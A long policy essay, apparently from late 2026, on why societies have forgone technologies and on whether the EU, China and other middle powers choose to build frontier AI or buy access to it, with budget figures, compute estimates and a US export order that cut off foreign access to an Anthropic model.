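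A law against editing human embryos is easier to maintain because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease have a cheap substitute. A clinic can already test several of their embryos and implant a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, about half the embryos will be free of it. Editing offers something new mainly to the few couples who can't produce a healthy embryo, such as two parents who both have the same recessive disease, so nearly everyone bound by the law gives up little. Geoengineering has no such substitute, since cutting emissions costs far more, and opposition to it may be harder to maintain if warming gets worse.

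Italy gave up nuclear power even though it had many nuclear engineers and good commercial reasons to use them. Strong public revulsion and the option of importing power and gas were enough, but that kind of revulsion can't be produced on purpose. Korzekwa notes that people could have responded to Chernobyl by demanding better reactors, and many instead decided there should be none.

In nearly every case, somebody had the power to say no and lost little by saying it, which is why the table omits this condition. A grant officer who refuses a risky experiment does not bear the loss of the vaccine it might have produced. Korzekwa makes this point about regulators, whom the public blames for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. If this explains the halts, then what matters most about a technology is whether such a person has to approve it. But with six conditions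 and seven cases, many explanations would fit equally well.

### Whether there was enough money to tempt anyone

A sceptic can say that these moratoria held because little money was at stake. The AI Impacts figures run to trillions of dollars, but those are benefits to the whole world, and O in the earlier rule counts only what the builder can keep. AI Impacts puts a large country's net gain from geoengineering at around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global figure. A coastal city could build sea walls instead for a similar price or less, and an oil company would barely break even. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

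The sceptic's view that moratoria hold only while there is little money at stake fits gain-of-function research and mirror organisms, which nobody was about to sell. It also fits recombinant DNA, where the pause came before the industry existed. The NIH loosened its rules in the same years that Genentech and others showed there was money in gene splicing, although the good safety record would also explain the loosening. The halts on embryo editing and geoengineering are coming under pressure as investors arrive.

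Nuclear power is the best example of countries giving up a useful technology. Italy and Germany abandoned it even though it worked, their own companies could build it and other countries profited from it. But Germany's phase-out added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, or about $20 per inhabitant, which most people would not have noticed on their bills. Voters can more easily refuse a technology when the cost is spread so thinly. They became less willing to do so when energy got expensive. In 2025, three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, Belgium's parliament repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power.

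So the money objection holds for companies but only partly for governments. Frontier AI developers can keep a large share of the value they create, and Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter is larger than anything a company gave up in these cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly observes that unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any reward, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge of it. AI has these features weakly or not at all. A government considering a national model is closer to the countries that could have paid for geoengineering, because private users would get much of the benefit.

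Two other differences further weaken the precedents. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. He also notes that the danger from reactors grows roughly with their number, so a norm that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that stopped nine developers out of ten might reduce the danger very little.

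### Counting the failures

AI Impacts deliberately collected cases of people resisting technological temptations, so its list can't show how often people resist. Maas thinks historians' selection has the opposite bias, because abandoned weapons are less well remembered than those that were built, and some were never recorded at all. His examples include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He argues that people later tend to assume such projects could never have worked, and so overlook the restraint.

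Both biases exist, but nobody knows the size of either, so we can't assume they cancel out. Maas's list also mixes motives, as he acknowledges. Fear of accidents helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft, but so did its cost, and conflicts of interest among officials ended a French hovertrain project. These cases show that a technology that looked inevitable can disappear, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would give up one that was about to deliver its benefits.

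Some halts failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Secrecy was easy, there were no inspections, and the army wanted the weapons. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Three years later Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on stem-cell research, and in 2009 President Obama lifted the limit. Some people felt real revulsion at the research, but the public was divided and patients' groups wanted the cures.

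The United States tried to lead by example on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. President Gerald Ford announced a temporary halt at home in 1976, and Jimmy Carter extended it indefinitely the next year. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, calls the strategy "desist and discourage", because the US government hoped other countries would hold back too. Most countries with nuclear power chose not to reprocess, though fresh uranium fuel was a ready substitute and many might have done so anyway. France, Japan, Russia and Britain went ahead with reprocessing.

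## Governments that choose to buy or adapt frontier AI

Most countries with nuclear power could give up reprocessing fairly easily because they could buy fresh uranium instead. Similarly, as long as American companies sell access to their frontier models, a government without its own can let its companies and hospitals use some of the best systems in the world for a fee, without paying to develop them. In 2026 the European Union publicly debated whether to accept this arrangement, and von der Leyen argued both sides within eleven weeks.

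### What a speech or a budget can prove

Governments will keep most of their internal papers on these decisions closed for years, so the evidence for now is speeches, strategies and budgets. A speech shows when a government held a position but is weak evidence of its motive. When von der Leyen spoke about AI in November, she had just met the national leaders she was about to ask for money, so she had good reason to make the need for it look large.

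Budgets are better evidence, because a government can't spend the same money twice. But announced sums often include private money that nobody has yet promised. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) separates the European Union's stated needs from its programmes.

| Sum | Purpose | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least €500 billion | Computing capacity | The Commission's estimate of what Europe needs |
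| €200 billion | AI investment of all kinds (InvestAI) | Fundraising goal, public and private |
| Up to €30 billion | "Gigafactories", large shared computing centres | Investment goal, launched in July |
| €20 billion | A fund within InvestAI to attract private money | Proposed |
| €525 million | A platform for designing chips | Committed |

The Commission has firmly committed only the smallest sum in the table, and the stated need is almost a thousand times larger. The gigafactories also look modest. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would build slightly less than one gigawatt across seven sites, while OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts in December 2025.

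### The European Union from September to November

In her address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen no longer treated a European AI as essential to independence. She pointed instead to the value of Europe's industrial data and promised initiatives in sectors that have it, namely health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026).

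Von der Leyen also wanted to slow the leading developers, and proposed a meeting of the main laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces the phrase to an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published four days earlier. Amodei had asked rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Von der Leyen argued that if the people building self-improving models think it is time to slow down, politicians should agree. She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

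The European Union has no frontier laboratory, so it would lose little from a slower race, and its own developers would gain time to catch up. Its proposal therefore shouldn't be counted as restraint. The fear of dangerous models may be sincere, but the speech isn't evidence of that, because a government that cared only about catching up would have made the same proposal. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said it still lacked clear red lines and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control.

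In February 2026 the European Commission had meanwhile launched a contest to fund one frontier project and close what EuroHPC JU (2026), the Union's supercomputing body, called the "strategic gap" in high-end AI. On 19 June it announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages that performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it would show that Europe can "match the best". Marchandon, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, reports that the German research organisation Fraunhofer is a partner.

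The contest asked for more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was the size of a leading open model in 2024. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

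6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Grok 4 used about thirteen times as much compute. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design that would reduce the compute needed further. Domyn may go well beyond the minimum, but a model of the minimum size, arriving in mid-2027, would be behind the frontier. Virkkunen's promise and von der Leyen's speech therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the Union can pay for such a model and still leave the frontier to others.

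The tone had changed by 13 November, when the Union's leaders met in Dublin. According to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), it was their first summit with AI as a separate item on the agenda. Von der Leyen said afterwards that Europe needed at least €500 billion and lacked large investment in chips and computing power. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported that the money would also go towards Europe's own top models. On 30 November she warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others".

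That day the Commission also received a plan from Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, that was much closer to the September speech. "The winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI," he wrote, but the society that uses it best. *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the Union aims to triple its share of the world's AI computing capacity to 15% by 2030, mostly with private money. A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same figure two days before the September speech, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026).

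If the world's AI computing capacity grows fourfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold to triple its share. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Europe's current 5% share came to more than 600,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using.

The advocates of faster spending also set deadlines. In May Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, told French lawmakers that the next 24 months would be decisive, according to the French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Aghion's group gave Europe a year, and Snabe gave it 12 to 18 months, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). These deadlines all fall between September 2027 and May 2028, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since everyone who set one wanted Europe to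 move faster.

### People who sell models and people who buy them

Mensch set out the case for building in an essay of 15 October, "Build or surrender", which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He argued that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, or nearly €600 per inhabitant. Whoever owns a closed model sets its price and decides what customers may do with it and which versions stay available. Five days later he said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

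Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, says software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. If the engineers are in Munich and the model is American, money that used to stay in Europe as wages now leaves as fees. He wants Europe to own "the whole value chain of AI".

Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, takes the opposite view. Like von der Leyen in September, he argues that the gains come from using frontier AI, not from building it. There is some evidence for this in Europe. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37% of European companies use AI, and that in Finland 66% do, more than double the American share.

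Each of these executives has a commercial interest in his answer. Mistral sells models and would benefit from public money and contracts, while a company that builds on other people's models wants the best one at the lowest price, wherever it comes from. They may be right, but their views are poor evidence of what Europe as a whole would gain.

The fees that worry Kutylowski do not yet produce a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid about 97 cents for each dollar it spent. A European owner in the same position would be subsidising its customers, though its engineers' salaries and data centres would be in Europe. Building would be profitable only if the owner could charge much more later, so Kutylowski's argument depends on the same forecast of higher prices as Mensch's warning.

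Forecasts differ on whether a lead in AI will last. Economists at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, expect frontier models to converge quickly, because computing gets more efficient and developers can't stop others from learning from their models' answers. They see little point in "a race nobody can dominate for long". A comment published by VUB, a Brussels university, assumes instead that each improvement in the best models helps them improve further, so competing at the top is "simply impossible" for Europe.

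Both conclude that Europe should not race, but their advice on everything else is very different. If Bruegel is right, a good second-rank model is cheap and several suppliers will always compete, so depending on foreigners is a small risk. The VUB comment implies that dependence could be permanent, which would make the terms of Europe's access matter more than anything it builds. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six or seven months, which fits Bruegel's view somewhat better, at least for now. The gap is weak evidence about what happens once models do most of the research on their successors.

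National politics also affects whose forecast influences policy. Mistral is based in Paris, and President Emmanuel Macron wants European governments to give European companies their first big contracts. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has insisted that European resilience must not mean excluding foreign partners. Solingen found a similar split over nuclear policy between governments that relied on protected industries and those that relied on foreign investors.

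### The order of June 2026

Buying frontier AI is a good substitute for building it only if the buyer can rely on the seller, as an ally must rely on a security guarantee. A promise of access to a model is weaker in one respect, because it comes from a company and that company's government can overrule it.

Europeans saw this in June 2026. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June. According to the VUB comment, customers learned within two weeks that the US government had decided to restrict the model to American citizens, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by citizenship. Fortune's *Europe's tech sovereignty is facing its biggest test yet* (2026) describes an order to cut off foreign access to the company's most advanced models, then Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5.

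The Reuters report on Domyn called the measure export controls. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, which may be why the order was based on citizenship. The legal form matters to European customers because the government can apply such a rule to any American supplier it names. A bank that splits its work between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is protected against a failure at one company, but the US government could still restrict all three.

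The interruption was short, and Fortune wrote that Europe's fears had been "briefly realized". But at the end of November, NewsIreland.EU still listed President Trump's restrictions on foreign access to advanced models, along with China's proposed export controls, among the reasons the EU feared being locked out. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it had been testing Mythos 5 in July. A government with useful evaluators seems to have had a way to get access, but that access does not help a British manufacturer.

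A short interruption costs little in itself. Norland, the invented country, valued five years of foreign access at 100. Losing one month out of sixty would cost it less than 2. The June order matters as information about how likely a long interruption is. Let p be the chance that Norland loses access for the whole five years. Its expected value of access falls from 100 to 100(1 − p), and the gain from building becomes

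v = 150 − 100(1 − p) − 5 = 45 + 100p.

Norland builds when this exceeds the cost of 60, which happens when p is above 0.15. A government that had put the risk at 2% could double or triple its estimate after June and still prefer to buy, while one that had already put it at 12% might decide to build. So the same event could rationally lead one middle power to build and another to keep buying.

Governments can remove some of the risk of being cut off without building their own models. A government can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, where no foreign order can switch it off. Italy and Czechia apply this logic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek by restricting remote use of its models while allowing locally hosted copies. However, such a copy is some months out of date, and it gets older if the developer stops publishing. A treaty could also bind the American government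 instead of an American company, although Washington can break treaties. Europe could also threaten to answer a cut-off by withholding the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which are needed to produce the most advanced chips. This would deter the United States only as long as both sides believed that the Netherlands would carry out the threat.

### Whether demand for European models rose

The earlier rule predicts that worse access will lead to more building, but the dates give this only mixed support. The Commission launched its model contest four months before the June order, and Mensch was warning French lawmakers in May, so the order can't explain either. Three months after the order, von der Leyen told the Parliament that Europe could leave the frontier to others. The rule predicts the opposite, assuming she took the order as a sign that access had worsened.

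The discussion did change after the order. Fortune found that AI sovereignty had risen rapidly up the agenda of European policymakers since then, and in November von der Leyen used much stronger language about dependence. But between June and November, China also proposed controls on its own AI exports, and the leading models improved a great deal. Any of these could have changed minds in Brussels.

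Mistral, the largest European developer, is the best place to look for actual demand. Investors valued it at €21 billion in September 2026, up from about €12 billion a year earlier, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. This growth may not be a response to June, because investors were already putting more money into AI developers generally. Anthropic's valuation, for example, roughly doubled from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Growth in Mistral's sales to European governments would be better evidence than its valuation, because those customers have the most to fear from an American order.

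Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Soares and Jahangir that the Union had changed its framing but had not effectively reduced its dependence. By the end of November the new demand had appeared in speeches, targets and one proposed financing plan, but little of it had been included in a budget.

### Countries that build below the frontier

Other middle powers have made quieter choices. Most of them buy American models for general use while also paying for something smaller at home.

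| Country | Domestic effort | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A model with about a trillion parameters, from a company backed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others | About ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years, planned in late 2025 |
| South Korea | A contest among national teams | About ₩530 billion ($380 million) at the start |
| Canada | Public computing centres and support for the developer Cohere | C$2 billion over five years |
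| United Kingdom | Public computing, an investment unit and a testing institute | Up to £500 million for the investment unit |
| Switzerland | Apertus, an open model from public universities | 70 billion parameters, released in 2025 |

Japan's plan is the most ambitious, but it comes to about $1.3 billion a year, roughly a fifteenth of what Anthropic appears to spend on making models. Japanese businesses have invested far more in foreign AI. SoftBank, the country's best-known technology investor, has put more than $30 billion into OpenAI. Its large stake gives Japan a form of access that a subscriber lacks, although neither a shareholder nor a subscriber can overrule an export order.

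South Korea has been unusually open about aiming below the top. When its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, it asked for models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones. It planned to drop the weakest teams every few months, and in January 2026 it removed Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because a component of Naver's model came from China's Alibaba. The government was evidently paying for the ability to build without foreign parts, not just for a working model, since a model with a borrowed component would have served Korean users just as well. In October 2025, Nvidia also agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, about a fifth of them for the government and most of the rest for Korean companies. Of the countries in the table, South Korea best fits the definition of hedging.

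Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-eightieth of Grok 4's total. The universities published the model, its training data and the methods, and the model covers more than a thousand languages. The project trains Swiss engineers and gives hospitals and public offices a system they can inspect, but Apertus would not replace a frontier model that a foreign government had switched off. Canada's programme does more for companies, giving Cohere, a commercial developer, C$240 million towards computing. But the programme's budget would pay for only a few weeks of a leading laboratory's work each year.

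Britain is a different case because it already has frontier researchers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it has been American-owned since Google bought it in 2014. The government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on using their models in public services, and it puts much of its effort into testing other developers' systems. This gives it knowledge and some influence with the laboratories. Its plan to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 keeps open the option of training models, though ministers have not said they intend to train a frontier model.

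An AI hedge loses value as the frontier advances, a serious drawback that nuclear hedging lacks. A country that learned to build a simple centrifuge in the 1980s can still use that knowledge to make a bomb, and a neighbour's better bomb would not make it weaker. The largest AI training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a national laboratory whose computing budget stays the same for two years falls from, say, a tenth of the frontier to a 250th. Norland would have to keep increasing the three billion dollars it paid for its hedge as the frontier grows, or the hedge would lose most of its value. This makes the intermediate position less stable than it was for Sweden or Japan in the nuclear case, and a finance ministry will sooner or later ask whether to spend much more or stop.

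The argument is weaker for a country that only wants to be able to follow the leaders. South Korea's 95% target rises as the frontier advances, but if the experience of Chinese developers is a guide, the cost of reaching it grows more slowly than the cost of leading.

### An allied project

Middle powers that can't afford to keep up alone might manage it together. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes about AI and middle powers, has argued both for importing access to frontier AI and for an allied frontier project costing about $500 billion. That is close to the €500 billion that von der Leyen says the EU needs by itself.

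At Epoch AI's prices, building a one-gigawatt data centre and running it for five years costs $42.5 billion. If an alliance spent the whole $500 billion on data centres, it would get

500 / 42.5 ≈ 11.8 gigawatts.

At OpenAI's December 2025 ratio of chips to power, that is about 10.8 million H100 equivalents, or six times what OpenAI was using. The alliance would get less because it would also have to pay researchers, though newer chips do more work per watt. A project that spends the money evenly over five years would have about a fifth of the capacity after one year, and the leaders will have grown by then too.

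The Union could supply the power. Running 11.8 gigawatts all year takes about 103 terawatt-hours, or roughly 4% of the Union's electricity consumption. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that Europe had installed more than 80 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the past year and that six times as much was waiting for a grid connection. The project's main shortage would therefore be grid connections, and a grid can take years to build.

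Chips would be harder to obtain. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the best ones, so an alliance formed to avoid being subject to US government decisions would still need that government's consent to buy them. Some members would have leverage, because the Netherlands makes the key chipmaking machines and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. The project could probably start only if that leverage were enough to secure US consent.

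Politics may be the greatest obstacle. The partners would have to agree on where to put the data centres, who may use the finished model, and who can order it switched off. If France could cut off Canada, Canada would have replaced one doubtful supplier with another. Kennedy's shared Atlantic nuclear force, an earlier attempt at joint ownership, was never created. Airbus is a more encouraging precedent. France and Germany founded it in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it succeeded, but it needed subsidies for decades, and its customers could wait. The European Union has taken a small step by offering Canada an associate membership that would include a technology alliance, and by promising to work with like-minded partners on testing models, but neither plan includes building a model.

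A credible plan to build frontier AI together can improve the terms on which governments import it if they make the plan first, because a supplier has less power over a customer who could leave. But suppliers can see how much money is behind the plan. A €525 million plan is unlikely to sway an American government, while one with several tens of billions of euros might get Europe dependable access even if the model is never finished.

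### Whether Europe is declining or unable

The European Union meets the condition on means only in part. It has the money, since a developer that spends $20 billion a year on making models would cost about 0.1% of the Union's yearly output. Von der Leyen said in September that the conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz had added €90 billion to Europe's bill for imported fossil fuels, which would have paid for about five years of such a developer. She also said that the Union had raised defence spending by almost 80% in five years, so its governments can find large sums quickly when they feel threatened enough.

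Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That would match the fifth-largest developer if it were combined, but many companies, universities and public bodies share it, and some of it probably belongs to American cloud companies. Europe has also produced many of the people needed to build frontier AI, though a large number of them work for American companies. No outside power is known to have tried to stop Europeans from training a large model, so the condition on freedom is easier for Europe to meet than it was for the Warsaw Pact.

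In two speeches, von der Leyen gave different reasons for Europe's holding back. In September she said Europe could gain more by applying the technology than by developing it, which would make holding back a choice. In November she said Europe lacked investment in chips and computing power, which suggests it wanted to build but couldn't yet. The two reasons can also be combined, as in the VUB comment, which treats building a top model as impossible and therefore advises against trying.

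I think Europe has had a real choice about how far to follow the leaders in frontier AI, but not really about whether to lead. Nothing it has done in 2026 could put it in the lead within a year or two, and the European Union has not budgeted for that. Europe can afford to follow and is doing so through Mistral and the EUROPA consortium, but at a lower level than it could afford. That lower level reflects a mostly collective decision to spend too little to be independent, which came from disagreement between governments as much as from anybody's judgement about value.

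The financing proposal that von der Leyen promised in Dublin will make it easier to judge whether Europe lacks the means to build frontier AI or does not want to. If national governments pay for the computing capacity and European developers then build close to the frontier, lack of means was the main obstacle. If the capacity arrives and its owners use it mostly to run American models for European factories, the September speech will look like an accurate account of what Europe wanted. If governments refuse to provide the money, outsiders will still not know whether they thought the technology was not worth the price or could not agree on who should pay.

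## China: adoption first, and whether that is restraint

China is much closer to the frontier than Europe, and its government is the best placed to challenge the United States. Experts consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) say that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year. Chinese firms built them with a fraction of the investment. VandeHei ranks Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, first among the Chinese models. Yet many specialists say that the Chinese government is not racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

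China's computing capacity gives some idea of whether it had a choice. A vice-minister of industry put the total at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June, or 2.185 × 10^21 operations a second, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Chinese officials usually count this at 16-bit precision, at which one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. On that basis the whole country had about 2.2 million H100 equivalents, while OpenAI alone had 1.7 million six months earlier. Suppose the state took a tenth of this capacity and ran it at a third of its rated speed. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take

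5 × 10^26 / (2.185 × 10^21 × 0.1 × 1/3) ≈ 6.9 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 80 days. A final run accounts for only about a tenth of a leading developer's research computing, so the whole project would occupy those chips for more than two years. The chips are also scattered. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic about China's AGI ambitions, and the sceptic pointed out that many chips sat underused in small clusters. Beijing could probably gather enough to follow the leaders closely, but it would have to take them from the companies and services that it wants to use AI.

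### What the AI Plus directive asks for

The main evidence that Beijing puts adoption first is the State Council's *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Action* (2025), a directive that China's cabinet released on 26 August 2025. The name means AI plus some other field, and the cabinet chose six: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Nobody has explained how to measure this. People whom the China specialist Matt Sheehan consulted could not agree on whether the percentages covered the six fields or the whole economy, as Sheehan reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*

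The directive contains no budget. The cabinet told officials to increase financial support, use government purchasing and encourage investors who will wait for returns. It listed priorities for funding, including AI chips, very large computing clusters, shared datasets, open-source projects and test sites for applications. Sheehan compares such documents to a call that local officials and companies answer with their own funds. After a similar plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put $1.3 billion into an AI venture fund.

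China had less money available for AI in 2025. Sheehan cites estimates that government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to 19%, and that private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. The Bank of China pledged about $28 billion a year for five years, but that covers robots, new materials and drones as well as AI models and chips.

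The directive contains neither the Chinese term for AGI nor any target for how capable Chinese models should become. The cabinet did ask for new model architectures and more efficient training, and it encouraged researchers to explore AI's "no man's land". But these requests take up a few lines in a document mostly about factories, schools, clinics and public offices.

In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of the government's influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. According to an account quoted in Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature considered AGI a distant goal, although some had called for an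 AGI "moonshot" the year before.

Not every adviser agreed. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. These accounts are also more than a year old, and doubts about timing can fade quickly. But as recently as April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan told the US Congress in written testimony that Chinese policymakers cared more about other AI races than the one to AGI.

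### A term with two translations

Much of the dispute is about one phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for its development in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's believer takes this as a long-term commitment to AGI. The sceptic replies that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, soon explained the phrase as the opposite of "specialised" AI and said the technology was in its early stages. When the industry ministry then funded projects under this heading, it asked for data centres with 1,024 chips, far too few for a frontier model.

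The phrase returned in the five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, the government will encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan disagrees in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), translating the phrase as "general-purpose AI".

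The plan's wording suggests that it means AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, so the drafters seem to have meant something else by the first phrase. Xinhua, the state news agency, also used the words "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). But the translation doesn't settle what the drafters mean by AGI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, holds that AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and adjust its actions to what it finds. A government that accepted this definition might invest in robots and never hurry to build the self-improving software that American laboratories expect.

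The phrase takes up less than a sentence of a plan about 140 pages long. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omitted it, and Costigan infers that Beijing sees AGI as worth pursuing but not urgent. The plan also promises only "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters. Yet AI as a whole has become far more important to the planners. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

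### The case that Beijing wants both

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Matthew Johnson argues that the party pursues adoption and AGI together. In his account, adoption brings growth and public support, while breakthroughs in general models free China from foreign technology. He traces the aim from a 2017 plan for AI through Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore the frontier. Beijing's city government helped to found an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted a programme for general AI in 2023. Anhui province followed, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

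The local programmes are Johnson's best evidence, because officials put money and staff into them. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that their details are mostly about uses such as health care and city management. This fits Johnson's view that the two aims go together, but it also fits the view that local officials used a fashionable word for ordinary projects. Johnson is less convincing on the AI Plus directive. He says it made applied AGI a national benchmark, but he infers this from its references to AI agents and large models. By that reasoning, almost any government that promotes AI agents is pursuing AGI. He also interprets the disputed phrase in the 2017 plan as AGI, but then writes that policy in those years did not use the term.

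Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 support both sides. Johnson quotes his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Rinehart quotes the call for an "application-oriented approach" in the state broadcaster's headline on the same meeting.

Several Chinese companies state their aims much more openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, regards AGI as certain and names superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that nobody yet knows how to get there.

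Talk of AGI can be advertising, and Qian notes that the head of Z.ai described his path to AGI shortly before the company sold shares. Spending is a better guide to a company's aims. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $52 billion on computing over three years, or $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Alibaba's planned spending is too low for it to lead, but high for a company with no interest in frontier AI.

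The laboratories' work matters more than the terms they use for it. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that learned from its own work and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI, and the institute presented its research in the language of AI Plus. An analyst searching Chinese documents for American terms would have missed both.

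### Why the plans are weak evidence of intent

Public plans are instructions to officials and companies, who have their own aims. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research on AGI. Money labelled "adoption" can therefore pay for frontier work. A mayor can also describe an ordinary data centre as "AGI". In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati similarly treats the adoption targets as signals about where to direct effort.

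The drafters also know that American officials read these documents. A government that feared tighter American controls would have reason to emphasize AI in hospitals and factories even if it badly wanted AGI. American companies have the opposite incentive, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that they use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation, so alarming translations also call for caution.

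Most of China's military AI work is not on the public record. According to Janes, the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems, but a published outline does not show what the armed forces are building.

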